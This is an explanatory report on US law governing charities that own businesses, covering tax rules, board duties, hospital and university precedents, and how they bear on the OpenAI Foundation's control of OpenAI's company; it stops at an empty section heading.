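# Nonprofits that own large companies: precedents, mission control and the dispute over OpenAI

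## What a nonprofit is, and why it may own a business

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that makes ChatGPT. Its interest in that company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). People disagree about whether a charity in that position is ordinary or a betrayal. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI roughly $38 million in its early years, told a jury in 2026 that its founders had promised him a charity and then built a structure that made them rich. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk was suing because he "didn't get his way", as the Robert H. Smith School of Business reported in *Musk-OpenAI Trial Puts Nonprofit Law in Spotlight* (2026). The rules they were arguing about apply to every American charity.

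### Nonprofits, charities and foundations

A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but it has no owners to receive it. Carlson and Calder (2018) explain in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, a handbook chapter for state attorneys general, that a nonprofit corporation cannot issue stock, pay dividends to investors or pass profits to the people who control it. Lawyers call this the nondistribution constraint. A hospital that takes in $500 million and spends $480 million must use the remaining $20 million for the hospital's purposes. It can also pay its chief executive well, as long as the salary is reasonable for the work. Carlson and Calder concede that it can be hard to tell an unreasonable salary from a disguised distribution of profits.

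Many nonprofits are not charities. Chambers of commerce, labour unions and social clubs have no owners, but they exist to benefit their members. A charity must serve a charitable purpose, and the legal meaning of "charitable" is broad. The IRS, the federal tax agency, includes relief of the poor, the advancement of religion, education or science, and the defence of civil rights, among other purposes.

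A nonprofit incorporates under state law, which does not by itself bring any tax advantage. To get one, a charity usually applies to the IRS for recognition under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts it from income tax and lets its donors deduct their gifts. In return, the charity must operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes, and none of its earnings may go to insiders, as the IRS sets out in *Exemption requirements 501c3 organizations*. It also may not operate for the benefit of private interests more generally, the rule Musk invoked over OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. Despite the word "exclusively", a charity may run some unrelated business and pay tax on the income.

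Every 501(c)(3) organisation is either a public charity or a private foundation, and the IRS, in *EO operational requirements*, distinguishes them mainly by how involved the public is. Churches, hospitals and universities count as public charities because of what they do, and other organisations can qualify by raising money from many donors. A private foundation is typically funded by one family or company and mainly makes grants to others. Private foundations face much tighter limits on owning businesses than public charities do. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, as The New York Times noted in a report that Slashdot quoted in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

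### Who holds the directors to the mission

A board of directors governs a charity, and Carlson and Calder sort the legal duties each director owes it into three. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and make proper inquiries before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the charity's interests ahead of their own. The duty of obedience requires them to follow the law and keep to the charity's mission and governing documents. Directors are not liable for honest mistakes if they acted with ordinary prudence and reasonably believed they were serving the charity. Under the model statute that most states have adopted in some version, a director can do business with the charity if the director fully discloses the interest, the deal is fair and a majority of the disinterested directors approve it.

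A charity's directors, unlike a business's, owe a duty of obedience to its mission. They are responsible for how well the charity serves that mission, even when the organisation is rich and growing. A shoe manufacturer's directors can move the company into software because it is more profitable, but a museum's directors cannot turn to running hospitals for that reason. They can amend the charity's purposes, but as Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, they have to follow procedures that typically involve notice to regulators, and the assets the charity already holds remain devoted to charity. Some states do not list obedience as a separate duty. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in its *Guide for Board Members of Charitable Organizations* (2022), names only care and loyalty, but it tells board members that they owe both duties to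 the charitable mission at least as much as to the organisation itself, which has much the same effect.

The directors of a business answer to its shareholders, who elect them and can sue them. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it serves are often too scattered, or too far in the future, to organise, so the state attorney general holds its directors to account. Carlson and Calder write that in most states only the attorney general has standing (the right to bring a case) when someone misappropriates charitable funds or a director breaches a duty.

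In the fifteenth century, English courts began enforcing charitable trusts, which are legal duties to use property for a specified charitable purpose, and the attorney general gradually became responsible for protecting them. The US Supreme Court accepted in 1844 that courts could enforce such trusts even without a state statute. Starting with New Hampshire in 1943, states passed laws requiring charities to register and report, which gave attorneys general a routine way to find out what charities were doing. Today an attorney general who finds abuse can typically ask a court to remove directors, appoint a receiver or dissolve the corporation. Charities must often notify the attorney general before merging or selling major assets, but the attorney general cannot direct their day-to-day affairs.

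The attorneys general of Delaware and California both oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, Delaware's because it incorporated there and California's because nearly all its charitable assets are there. The IRS oversees it too, but Aprill and colleagues point out that a charity generally satisfies federal tax law by pursuing any valid exempt purpose, even if it isn't the one in its founding documents.

This may not work well. Aprill and colleagues describe regulators' budgets as depleted and Delaware as remarkably hands-off, and they found it unclear whether anyone other than an attorney general or a current or former director could sue to protect the charitable interests in OpenAI. Rose Chan Loui, one of the three, was asked on the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Capitalisn't* (2025) what happens to a director who ignores the mission. She said the director would face removal and perhaps penalties, though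 the director's insurance would probably pay unless the negligence was total. She also said that unwinding a completed restructuring would be messy. If that is right, an attorney general has far more leverage before a deal closes than afterwards.

### Why put the business in a separate company

A charity may own a profit-making business even though it cannot distribute profits itself. *Benefits and Detriments of a Tax-exempt Organization's Use of a For-profit Subsidiary* (Nix, 2000), which the Smithsonian Institution's general counsel submitted to a lawyers' conference, states that US law clearly lets a tax-exempt organisation set up for-profit companies and own some or all of their stock. A for-profit subsidiary is a separate company that a nonprofit controls and that may pay profits to its owners. "Affiliate" is a broader term for any entity linked to the nonprofit by ownership or control,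 including a partnership the nonprofit shares with outsiders. The nondistribution constraint applies only to the nonprofit, so any other shareholders in a subsidiary can keep their dividends, while the nonprofit must spend its own on the mission.

A charity could also run the business itself. *Taking Care of Business*, by Levitt and Chiodini, gives the main reasons not to, and the most important one here is capital. A charity can borrow, ask for gifts and charge for its services, but unlike a company, it cannot sell shares in itself. OpenAI's board created its for-profit arm after deciding that gifts and grants would not raise enough money. A company can also offer employees equity, which helps it recruit when its competitors do the same.

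A nonprofit may also put a business in a separate company to limit its own liability. Levitt and Chiodini imagine a social service organisation that owns a day-care centre. If the centre is a separate company, a lawsuit against it should not endanger the organisation's programmes for at-risk teenagers.

Putting a business in a separate corporation can also protect a charity's tax exemption. A charity that runs too much unrelated business itself can lose its exempt status, and there is no clear threshold for how much is too much. A separate corporation pays its own tax, and its activity doesn't count as the charity's. Nix gives the example of an exempt organisation that managed museums for other nonprofits. It did well and formed a subsidiary so that it could also serve auction houses and art galleries.

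A separate company also has smaller advantages. It is easier to value and sell, and it discloses less to the public about its spending and possibly its pay. Its managers may welcome that privacy, but it makes the charity harder to monitor.

Worries about lawsuits and tax status are usually reasons to separate a business from the charity's charitable work. The need for investors and staff equity can arise just as easily within that work, if it is expensive enough.

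In either case, the two organisations need their own boards, meetings, minutes and bank accounts to stay separate. If the parent treats the company as one of its departments, a court or regulator may attribute the company's activities to the charity. Nix calls involvement in day-to-day management the critical factor. The parent can own all the stock, appoint the whole board and set long-range policy without much danger, and the IRS would need clear and convincing evidence to disregard the company's separate existence. Levitt and Chiodini stress that the charity must also receive at least fair market value for whatever it provides, so that charitable assets do not subsidise private investors.

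### Three jobs a company can do

Take an invented museum of shipbuilding. It is a public charity and spends $10 million a year on its collection, exhibitions and school visits.

Suppose first that the museum owns a company that runs a shop selling mugs and model boats. In a good year the company makes a profit of $400,000, pays $100,000 in tax and sends the other $300,000 to the museum as a dividend. The shop exists to earn money for the mission. If it closed, the museum would have to find 3 percent of its budget elsewhere, but every exhibition could still open. The museum shop came up as a comparison at the OpenAI trial, and the comparison is appealing partly because hardly anybody objects to museum shops.

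Now suppose that the museum's conservators have invented a way to preserve waterlogged timber, and the museum sets up a laboratory company to use it. An appraiser values the method and equipment at $3 million. An outside investor adds $2 million in cash, so the museum takes 60 percent of the shares and the investor 40. If the museum had accepted only 40 percent, it would have given the investor $1 million of charitable property. The laboratory treats the museum's own ships and, for a fee, other people's. If it distributes a profit of $500,000, the museum gets $300,000. But this company also carries out part of the museum's mission of saving old ships, and profit and mission will sometimes conflict. For example, a yacht owner might offer double the usual fee for the month the laboratory had set aside for a medieval hull. The investor would take the yacht, but the decision belongs to whoever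 has the final say over the laboratory's work.

A nonprofit can have that say without owning most of the shares. Aprill and colleagues describe a 2004 IRS ruling about a university and a video-training business that formed a company to train teachers. Each owned half the company and chose half its board, but the university alone approved the curriculum, training materials, instructors and standards for passing. The IRS concluded that the venture did not endanger the university's tax exemption, as it was a small part of the university's activities.

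In the last version, the museum needs $50 million for a new building and moves nearly everything it has into an operating company: the ships, the galleries, the staff and the name. The appraiser values all this at $150 million, investors add the $50 million, and the museum ends up with 75 percent of the shares. The nonprofit itself now has only a board, two employees and those shares. Visitors notice no difference, but school visits lose money, and they now continue only if the company keeps running them. If it dropped them and its profits rose by $1 million, the nonprofit's share of the gain would be $750,000, but the museum would offer less. Chan Loui asked a similar question about OpenAI, whether philanthropy should take its share of the money and go, or whether it is more important to follow the purpose.

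St. David's, a hospital charity in Texas, contributed all its hospital assets to a partnership with a for-profit company. In 2003 a federal appeals court wrote that if the nonprofit "retains control" of such a partnership, the court would presume that the nonprofit's activities there mainly served the charitable purpose, so the main question is what counts as control.

A company's size does not show which job it does. If the model boats became a worldwide craze and the shop made $40 million a year, four times what the museum spends, its job would not change. The museum's work would still happen in the museum, and the directors could sell the shop and carry on. The operating company, by contrast, held almost everything from its first day, before it had grown. Whether a charity's company has become too big is a reasonable question about tax, and perhaps about the board's attention, but the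 answer does not settle whether the mission is safe.

A company can also combine work related to the nonprofit's purpose with unrelated work, or drift from one to the other. Nix works through an example from the tax regulations in which a museum's subsidiary earns $150,000 from tours and $350,000 from a gift shop. The calculation treats the tours as related to the museum's purpose and the shop as unrelated. If the timber laboratory gave all its time to yachts, its work would in effect be unrelated too.

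OpenAI's company employs the researchers and develops the technology, so it most resembles the museum that moved everything into its company. The job a company does for its nonprofit matters to most of the rest of this report, and the dispute over OpenAI is largely about which job its company was supposed to do.

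## How large a business US tax law lets a charity own

In August 1947 supporters of New York University's law school set up a charitable corporation in Delaware. A week later it used borrowed money to buy C. F. Mueller, a New Jersey macaroni manufacturer, and merged with it. The merged corporation went on making macaroni. Under its charter all the profit went to the university for the law school, the shares carried no right to dividends, and the directors worked without pay. The corporation claimed that it was a charity and therefore owed no income tax.

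### The macaroni case

In *C. F. Mueller Co. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1951), the Third Circuit reversed a Tax Court decision that a macaroni maker did not operate exclusively for charitable purposes. The judges reasoned that the statute required a charitable purpose but did not rule out any particular source of income. For more than thirty years, most courts had considered how an organisation used its money and ignored how it was made. Congress had kept the exemption almost unchanged, even after a 1942 hearing brought those decisions to its attention. The judges also noted that no private person stood to benefit.

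On this reasoning, a charity could have owned a business of any size tax-free, as long as the profits went to charity. But Learned Hand had dissented from the leading decision in 1938, and the Fourth Circuit followed his dissent in 1951. A later opinion, *Knapp Bros. Shoe Manufacturing Corp. v. United States*, lists two more decisions on Mueller's side and the Fourth Circuit's decision against it.

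By then Congress had already changed the law. Under the old law, an exempt manufacturer could undercut competitors that paid tax, and it could use untaxed profits to repay the loan that had bought the business. President Truman had asked Congress to close these "tax loopholes" without endangering the exemption itself. Starting with the 1951 tax year, the Revenue Act of 1950 ended the exemption for corporations like Mueller, which mainly ran a business and were charitable only in that a charity received the profits, and it taxed charities on income from unrelated businesses they ran themselves. The second rule kept a university from avoiding the first by absorbing the factory. The Third Circuit applied the old law because the case was about the last four months of 1947.

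Congress still let universities own factories, and Mueller stayed in business and paid tax. A 1970 Tax Court case, also called *C. F. Mueller Co. v. Commissioner*, concerned whether the company's payments to a foundation for the law school were gifts or disguised dividends to the university. A company can deduct gifts to charity, within limits, but not dividends. The commissioner wanted another $44,200 for 1959, which is the tax on $85,000 at the 52 percent rate of the time.

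### What a charity may do itself

Under Treasury regulations, a charity meets the requirement to operate "exclusively" for exempt purposes if it operates "primarily" for them. Activities that serve other purposes can make up only an insubstantial part of what it does.

Under the regulations, a charity can meet this requirement even if a business makes up a substantial part of its activities, as long as the business furthers the charity's exempt purpose. A university that charges tuition, for example, can sell as much education as it likes.

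The unrelated business income tax applies when a charity regularly carries on a trade or business that is not substantially related to its purpose. Under the 1950 law, a business does not count as related just because the charity needs the money, which is the opposite of the rule in Mueller's case. In two 1973 rulings, for example, the IRS treated an art museum's greeting cards as related because they reproduced works of art, but treated science books in a folk art museum's shop as unrelated. The charity pays the ordinary corporate rate, now 21 percent, on its unrelated profit.

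Congress exempted most investment income from this tax, including dividends, interest, royalties, most rent from land and buildings, and gains on the sale of shares. It wanted to tax charities that competed with businesses, and it did not regard holding shares as competing. So a charity that directly owns a macaroni factory pays tax on the profits, while a charity that owns shares in a macaroni company usually receives its dividends tax-free, after the company has paid its own tax.

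### Companies and partnerships

That difference depends on treating the company as a separate taxpayer, even if the charity owns all of it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moline Properties, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1943), which did not involve a charity. Moline Properties had one shareholder and sold property at a profit in 1935 and 1936. The Court decided that the profit was the company's income, not the shareholder's. It held that a corporation formed to satisfy creditors or for its owner's convenience "remains a separate taxable entity" if it had a business purpose or went on to do business. In a 1949 case about the National Carbide Corporation, the Court added that even complete ownership, with the control that comes from it, does not change who owes the tax.

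The same rule lets a charity's subsidiary grow without making the charity look more commercial, as long as the charity does not run the subsidiary day to day.

A partnership is different because it pays no income tax of its own. Each partner reports its share of the income, and the IRS treats a charity that is a partner as carrying on the partnership's business itself. Suppose a charity owns 30 percent of a partnership that earns $100 million from unrelated business. The charity has $30 million of unrelated income and owes $6.3 million in tax, even if the partnership keeps all the cash. The IRS also considers the business when deciding whether the charity operates primarily for exempt purposes, which is why its rulings on hospital joint ventures give so much weight to who controls the venture. Beaty's *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (2024) reports UCLA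 law professor Jill Horwitz's view that the charitable purpose must always take priority when the two sides of such a venture conflict.

Before its 2025 recapitalisation, OpenAI used both forms. Its nonprofit controlled a partnership, which owned most of a second company that had elected to be taxed as a corporation. Aprill and colleagues call the second company a "blocker", because it stopped any unrelated income from passing through the partnership to the nonprofit. The partnership agreement put the nonprofit's exempt purposes ahead of the other partners' profits. In its 2021 tax filing, OpenAI said it had no written policy on joint ventures but had taken "extensive steps to safeguard its exempt status". A public benefit corporation now runs the business and pays its own tax.

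### Why a royalty can be worth more than a dividend

Suppose a charity owns all of a company that earns $100 million before tax. The company pays 21 percent, or $21 million, in tax and sends the remaining $79 million to the charity as a dividend. The charity owes no tax on the dividend.

Now suppose the charity owns the company's brand and charges it a $40 million royalty. The company can deduct the royalty, so it pays $12.6 million in tax on the remaining $60 million and has $47.4 million left for a dividend. If royalties were always tax-free, the charity would keep $87.4 million, and the licence would have cut the government's tax revenue by $8.4 million. A large enough royalty would eliminate the company's tax and restore Mueller's advantage.

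Section 512(b)(13) of the tax code is meant to prevent this. It taxes a charity on interest, rent, royalties and annuities from a company it controls, to the extent that the payments reduce the company's unrelated profit. In the example, the charity pays 21 percent of $40 million, or $8.4 million, which brings its total back to $79 million. The section does not cover dividends, because the company has already paid tax on the profit they are paid from.

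| $ million | Dividend only | Royalty, section 512(b)(13) applies | Royalty, section 512(b)(13) does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's taxable profit | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Company's tax | 21 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Dividend to charity | 79 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Royalty to charity | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Charity's tax | 0 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Charity keeps | 79 | 79 | 87.4 |

The result in the last column can occur legally even when the charity owns the whole company. Section 512(b)(13) applies only to the extent that the company's business would be unrelated to the charity's purpose if the charity ran it. If the museum's timber laboratory treated only historic ships, the museum could collect a tax-free royalty on its method, and the laboratory could still deduct the payment.

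The section also does not apply unless the charity controls the business, which means owning more than half of a corporation's stock, by vote or value, or more than half of a partnership's profits or capital. Until 1997 the threshold was 80 percent. A charity that owns half or less can therefore receive tax-free royalties from an unrelated business, but the royalty must be a fair price for what the company licenses, and the other owners have their own reasons to check that it is.

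A nonprofit can control a company in the ordinary sense without controlling it under section 512(b)(13). In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit referred to its "control of the OpenAI for-profit entities" but answered no when asked whether it had a controlled entity under that section. Aprill and colleagues inferred from the same answer on an earlier return that the nonprofit held 50 percent or less.

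The recapitalisation may have changed the answer. The Foundation's stake is about 26 percent, well under half by value. But the test is "vote or value", and OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that the Foundation controls the company. If that control comes from voting stock, the Foundation could exceed the threshold by vote. This would matter only if the company paid the Foundation interest, rent or royalties and the business was unrelated to the Foundation's purpose. OpenAI would presumably say the business is related, since its 2024 return lists the company's video model, Sora, and a free reasoning model among the nonprofit's accomplishments.

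### The limit on private foundations

None of these rules limits how much of a company a charity may own, but section 4943 of the tax code sets a limit for private foundations. Congress added it in 1969, after complaints that rich families were taking tax deductions for giving company shares to foundations while keeping control of the companies.

A private foundation may generally hold up to 20 percent of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders hold. The insiders, whom the tax code calls disqualified persons, include the foundation's major donors, its managers and their families. The combined limit rises to 35 percent if people unconnected with the foundation have effective control of the company. A foundation may hold up to 2 percent regardless of what its insiders own.

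Suppose a foundation owns 26 percent of the voting stock of a $1 billion company, and the foundation's insiders own none. It is 6 percentage points over the limit, so its excess holding is worth $60 million. The first penalty is 10 percent of the excess, or $6 million, for each year the foundation stays over the limit. If it still has not sold the excess when the correction period ends, the second penalty is 200 percent of the excess, or $120 million. No foundation would choose to pay that, so in practice the rule forces a sale.

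If the founder's family also owns 9 percent, the foundation may hold only 11 percent, and its excess grows to 15 percentage points. But if outsiders control the company, the combined limit rises to 35 percent, which is exactly what the foundation and the family own together, so there is no excess.

A foundation that receives shares as a gift or bequest has five years to get under the limit, and the IRS can allow five more for an unusually large or complicated holding. The actor Paul Newman left his food company, Newman's Own, to a foundation when he died in 2008. Although the company already gave its profits to charity, the foundation owned 100 percent of it and so had until 2018 to sell at least 80 percent.

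Congress passed an exception in February 2018. It was written for Newman's Own, but any private foundation can use it if it meets these conditions:

- The foundation owns all the voting stock, and did not buy any of its interest in the business.
- The company pays its whole net operating income to the foundation within 120 days of the end of each tax year, apart from a reasonable reserve.
- No major donor or relative of one works for the company or helps to run it, and the company has made no outstanding loans to them.
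- Most of the foundation's board members are neither directors or officers of the company nor relatives of a major donor.

The exception doesn't cover a foundation with a 26 percent stake, or even a 99 percent stake. Congress was apparently willing to let a foundation own a whole business if nobody else could make money from it and the donor's family stayed out. A company that sells shares to outside investors can't meet the first condition unless those shares carry no votes.

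### Whether the limit applies to the OpenAI Foundation

The limit on business holdings does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, because it is a public charity. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a letter to California's attorney general that its founders believed a public charity would be the most effective way to pursue the mission. Some commentators thought the nonprofit had become a private foundation after the recapitalisation, but Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as a public charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that it therefore doesn't have to pay out 5 percent of its assets each year, which private foundations generally must do.

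The Foundation's classification depends on where its income comes from. On its 2024 return, OpenAI uses the test for publicly supported charities, which requires at least a third of a charity's support over five years to come from the public or from government. The nonprofit reported $7.7 million of public support out of a total of $8.9 million, or 86.75 percent. Nearly all the rest was investment income. In 2022 it received only $1,611 in gifts. These amounts are tiny beside the value of the company, but the test does not take the value of a charity's assets into account.

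The company's success could still threaten this status, because dividends count towards total support but not towards public support. If the company paid the Foundation $1 billion in dividends over five years, the Foundation would need about $500 million in qualifying gifts to keep public support at one third of the total. An alternative test requires only 10 percent, or about $111 million in gifts, if other facts also point to public support. A single private donor could not easily provide these sums, because one donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of total support. The calculation leaves out gains from selling shares, so the Foundation could pay for its grants by selling OpenAI stock without weakening its position on this test.

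If the Foundation did become a private foundation, it could face billions of dollars in penalties and required payouts. EconoTimes reported that its equity was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, not counting its rights to further shares. If that equity carried 26 percent of the votes and insiders held none, the excess 6 points would be worth about $32 billion. The first penalty would be about $3.2 billion a year and the second about $65 billion. The 35 percent limit would not apply, because it requires outsiders to control the company. A 5 percent payout on all $167 billion would be about $8 billion a year. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, although the recapitalisation came only in October.

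If OpenAI's charity were treated as a private foundation, it would have one good defence against the limit on business holdings. The limit does not cover a "functionally related business", which is one that carries out the foundation's own charitable purpose. OpenAI has said for years that the charity's purpose is to develop AI safely and that the company exists to do this. If the IRS accepted that, the foundation could own any share of the company. Tens of billions of dollars could then depend on whether the company carries out the mission or only earns money for it.

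### Size and the tax code

US tax law does not limit how large a company can be relative to the charity that owns it. Even the limit on private foundations is a percentage, so a foundation may own up to 20 percent of a company of any size. The tax code did not make it unlawful for OpenAI's nonprofit to be far smaller than the business it controlled. The nonprofit reported one employee in 2024 and $14.7 million in assets at the end of that year, and the business was valued at $157 billion that October.

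The nearest thing to a rule about size is a test of what a charity does with its wealth. In 1964 the IRS ruled on an organisation that earned most of its income by renting out a large commercial office building and gave grants to other charities. It found the organisation exempt because its charitable programme was "commensurate in scope" with its financial resources. The IRS has never turned this into a formula, but a charity that became enormously rich through its company and did very little with the money could lose its exemption, even if the company was run impeccably. The OpenAI Foundation's $41 million in grants was a small programme unless the company's research also counts as charitable work, in which case the grants were a minor part of a huge one.

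Tax specialists told Beaty in 2024 that OpenAI might have reached or exceeded the limits of its structure. They wanted to know what the company would owe the nonprofit if the nonprofit lost control, whether OpenAI was still pursuing its mission, and whether any director stood to gain from a restructuring. These questions matter more when more money is involved, but they could arise over a company worth $1 million. Any duty for OpenAI's company to stay small would have to come from something other than tax law, such as a promise to donors or the nonprofit's charter.

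## Hospitals and universities with commercial arms

Hospitals own some of the largest businesses in the American charitable sector. Ascension, a Catholic health system, had revenue of $25.3 billion in the year to June 2025 (Becker's ASC Review, *Ascension narrows operating loss as it pursues ASC expansion*). UPMC, which developed around the University of Pittsburgh's medical schools, took in $33.6 billion in 2025. Both are public charities, so the limit on private foundations' business holdings does not apply to them. Each has a nonprofit parent that controls many other organisations, some tax-exempt and some taxable.

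### Ascension

Ascension's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Supplementary Information* describes a Missouri nonprofit corporation whose subsidiaries are mostly local nonprofits that own and run hospitals. The parent is the shareholder of some subsidiaries and the "member" of others. A nonprofit's member has a role similar to a shareholder's and usually chooses the board. Ascension also has a sponsor, a body set up under Catholic Church law with five participating religious congregations. In Catholic health care, the sponsor normally keeps the power to appoint the parent's directors and approve changes to its mission.

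Several of the subsidiaries manage investments. One runs the Alpha Fund, in which Ascension is the majority investor but outsiders also have money. Others are general partners of venture capital funds and decide which private companies the funds invest in. Ascension's accounts list revenue by service and by who pays, and do not give the taxable units' share. But they suggest that the taxable units have not made much taxable profit. In June 2025 Ascension had about $498 million in potential tax savings, mainly from past losses, and valued them at nothing because it was unsure it could ever use them. At a combined tax rate of 25 percent, that would represent about $2 billion of losses.

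Ascension depends heavily on money from outside patient care. In fiscal 2025 it lost $491 million on operations but had net income of $918 million. The next year it lost $120 million on operations and had net income of $1.5 billion (Muoio 2026, *Ascension trims operating losses from $491M to $120M in FY2026*). Ascension counts most investment returns as non-operating income, so its investment business subsidizes its hospitals roughly as a shop subsidizes a museum, but on a scale that keeps the whole system solvent.

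Ascension's biggest recent purchase was AmSurg, which develops and manages outpatient surgery centres. Ascension paid $3.9 billion for it in June 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission required it to give up seven of the centres. The combined total was 300 centres in 35 states, according to Halleman (2026), in *Ascension closes AmSurg deal following FTC scrutiny*. Companies like AmSurg typically own their centres jointly with the surgeons who work there and share the profit with them. HealthSpan Partners, an affiliate of the Catholic system Bon Secours, raised its bid for Surgery Partners, a similar chain, to $6 billion in November, according to LaPointe (2026), in *HealthSpan Partners ups Surgery Partners offer to $6B after rival bid*.

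Ascension was giving up hospitals while it bought surgery centres. In March 2025 it sold nine in the Chicago area to Prime Healthcare, a for-profit chain, and a year later it had 90 hospitals left that it wholly owned or consolidated, according to Ascension (2026). A surgery centre can treat a cataract or a bad knee more cheaply than a hospital, so a health charity has good reason to want one. But it has no emergency room, so it sees few uninsured patients.

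### UPMC

UPMC's largest business is insurance. In its audited accounts for 2025, UPMC reported $17.6 billion in insurance premiums (52 percent of its operating revenue) and $13 billion from treating patients (39 percent). The 39 percent slightly understates the hospitals' share, because the accounts leave out payments between subsidiaries, including what UPMC's insurers pay its hospitals.

One reason the insurers are separate subsidiaries is that, since 1986, a charity has lost its tax exemption if selling commercial-type insurance is a substantial part of its activities. UPMC's for-profit companies had $1.35 billion in unused federal tax losses at the end of 2025, and the whole group recorded only $10.4 million in income tax that year. The note in the accounts with these figures also covers the tax rules for insurers' losses, which suggests that some of the insurers are among the taxable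 companies, but the accounts do not give those companies' revenue.

An arm of this size can help or hurt the hospitals. *UPMC reverses recent losses with $286M operating income in 2025* (Troy, 2026) reported that the insurance division lost $506 million in 2024, three times what the clinical services earned. The division made $68 million in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it made $329 million while health services lost $68 million (TribLive, 2026). It had earned $447 million by the middle of the year, which *UPMC Health Plan posts $447M operating income in first half of 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) attributed mainly to lower claims, along with some higher rates.

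Insurance has also caused the most serious dispute over UPMC's charitable duties. Its insurers compete with Highmark, a Pittsburgh insurer that also owns hospitals. In February 2019 Pennsylvania's attorney general, Josh Shapiro, sued UPMC, which was preparing to end most Highmark members' in-network access to its hospitals. UPMC would have had much less reason to turn those patients away if it had not owned an insurance business. Shapiro argued that a charity that had benefited from public support could not shut out patients for buying a rival's policy. UPMC replied that it had no duty to contract with a competitor. They signed a ten-year agreement that June, so no court decided whether the refusal would have breached UPMC's charitable duties.

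UPMC Enterprises, which develops and invests in health technology, is far smaller. The companies it controls had $118 million in revenue and $194 million in expenses in 2025. Gains on technology investments offset much of the shortfall, and the unit as a whole lost $28 million.

The University of Pittsburgh appoints a third of UPMC's board, and UPMC controls the boards of its subsidiaries. When the city of Pittsburgh sued in 2013 to make UPMC pay payroll tax, UPMC argued that its subsidiaries employed all the staff and it had no employees itself. A judge agreed and dismissed the case in 2014. A nonprofit parent with hardly anyone on its payroll was therefore a familiar arrangement before OpenAI's nonprofit reported having only one employee, though nearly all of UPMC's hospitals are also nonprofits with their own charitable duties.

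### University presses and a patent foundation

Oxford University Press is a department of the University of Oxford. It has no shareholders and no separate legal existence, although it sells hundreds of millions of pounds' worth of books and educational material a year. The university appoints a committee of academics, the Delegates, to oversee it. Cambridge University Press and Assessment, which publishes books and sets school examinations around the world, has the same status and answers to a similar committee, the Syndicate. Its revenue is about £1 billion, close to two-fifths of the University of Cambridge's total income in recent years. British tax authorities accepted in the 1970s that both presses were charitable.

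Because Oxford University Press is legally part of the university, Oxford does not need shares or a contract to control it, and no outside investor has a claim on the surplus. But the press still has to cover its costs. In 1998 it closed its list of living poets because the list earned too little, and many academics and writers protested that a university press existed to publish that kind of book. The Delegates, who govern the press, could have kept the list and accepted the cost, but they made the choice a commercial publisher would have made, even without outside investors to satisfy.

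Oxford University Press is a department of the university, but it works through subsidiaries abroad. In 2012 it agreed to pay nearly £1.9 million after its Kenyan and Tanzanian subsidiaries made improper payments to win schoolbook contracts.

The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) is legally separate from the University of Wisconsin. Alumni founded it in 1925 to hold the patents of Harry Steenbock and other researchers. Steenbock, a biochemist at the university, had found that ultraviolet light increased the vitamin D in food, which could prevent rickets. WARF licenses the patents, invests the proceeds and makes grants to the university. Its trustees choose their own successors, so the university cannot replace them if it disagrees with how they run the business or how much they give.

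WARF's early licensing shows how that can go wrong. It refused to license Steenbock's process to makers of margarine, which competed with Wisconsin's butter. In 1945, in a case that ended with the patents held invalid, the Ninth Circuit pointed out that margarine was the butter of the poor, whose children were most likely to have rickets. All of WARF's earnings went to university research. Asking where the profit goes is enough when a charity's company only raises money, as Mueller's macaroni factory did for New York University. But WARF also decided who could use a medical discovery, and spending the profit on research did not protect children who ate margarine from rickets.

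| | Legal form | Who chooses its board | Where a surplus goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford University Press | Department of the university | The university | The press and the rest of the university |
| Cambridge University Press and Assessment | Department of the university | The university | The press and the rest of the university |
| WARF | Separate nonprofit | Its own trustees | Grants to the university, investments and patenting |

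In all three cases, the money stays within charities. It is harder when a charity shares its work with a partner entitled to a profit.

### Sharing a hospital with a for-profit company

In the 1990s, for-profit chains, especially Columbia/HCA, were buying nonprofit hospitals or offering to run them jointly. A nonprofit could put its hospital into a partnership, take a share of the profits and spend it on health grants. The IRS treats a partner as carrying on the partnership's business itself, which raised the question of whether the nonprofit was still running a charitable hospital.

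The IRS set out its view in Revenue Ruling 98-15, which compares two hypothetical nonprofits that each own a hospital. Each nonprofit contributes its hospital and all its other operating assets to a limited liability company (LLC) taxed as a partnership. In each case, a for-profit hospital company also contributes assets, and each side receives an ownership share proportional to its contribution. Each nonprofit plans to use its share of the profits to make grants.

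The first nonprofit appoints three of the LLC's five directors and plans to choose community leaders who do no business with the hospital. The governing documents require the LLC to put serving a broad section of the community ahead of any duty to make money for the owners. The nonprofit's three directors can approve budgets, executives and changes in the hospital's services without the other two. An unrelated company manages the hospital under a five-year contract that can be renewed only if both sides agree. The IRS concluded that this nonprofit would keep its tax exemption.

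The second nonprofit appoints three of the LLC's six directors. The LLC's stated purpose is to own and operate health care facilities, and nothing obliges it to put the community ahead of profit. A subsidiary of the for-profit partner manages the hospital and can renew its own contract. The chief executive and chief financial officer both used to work for the partner. If the nonprofit wants to open a clinic for uninsured patients, it needs the support of at least one of the partner's appointees. The IRS concluded that this nonprofit would lose its exemption.

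The IRS ruled against the second nonprofit because it would no longer control the hospital, even though it would have given its profits as grants to the same kinds of cause as the first.

### Redlands and St. David's

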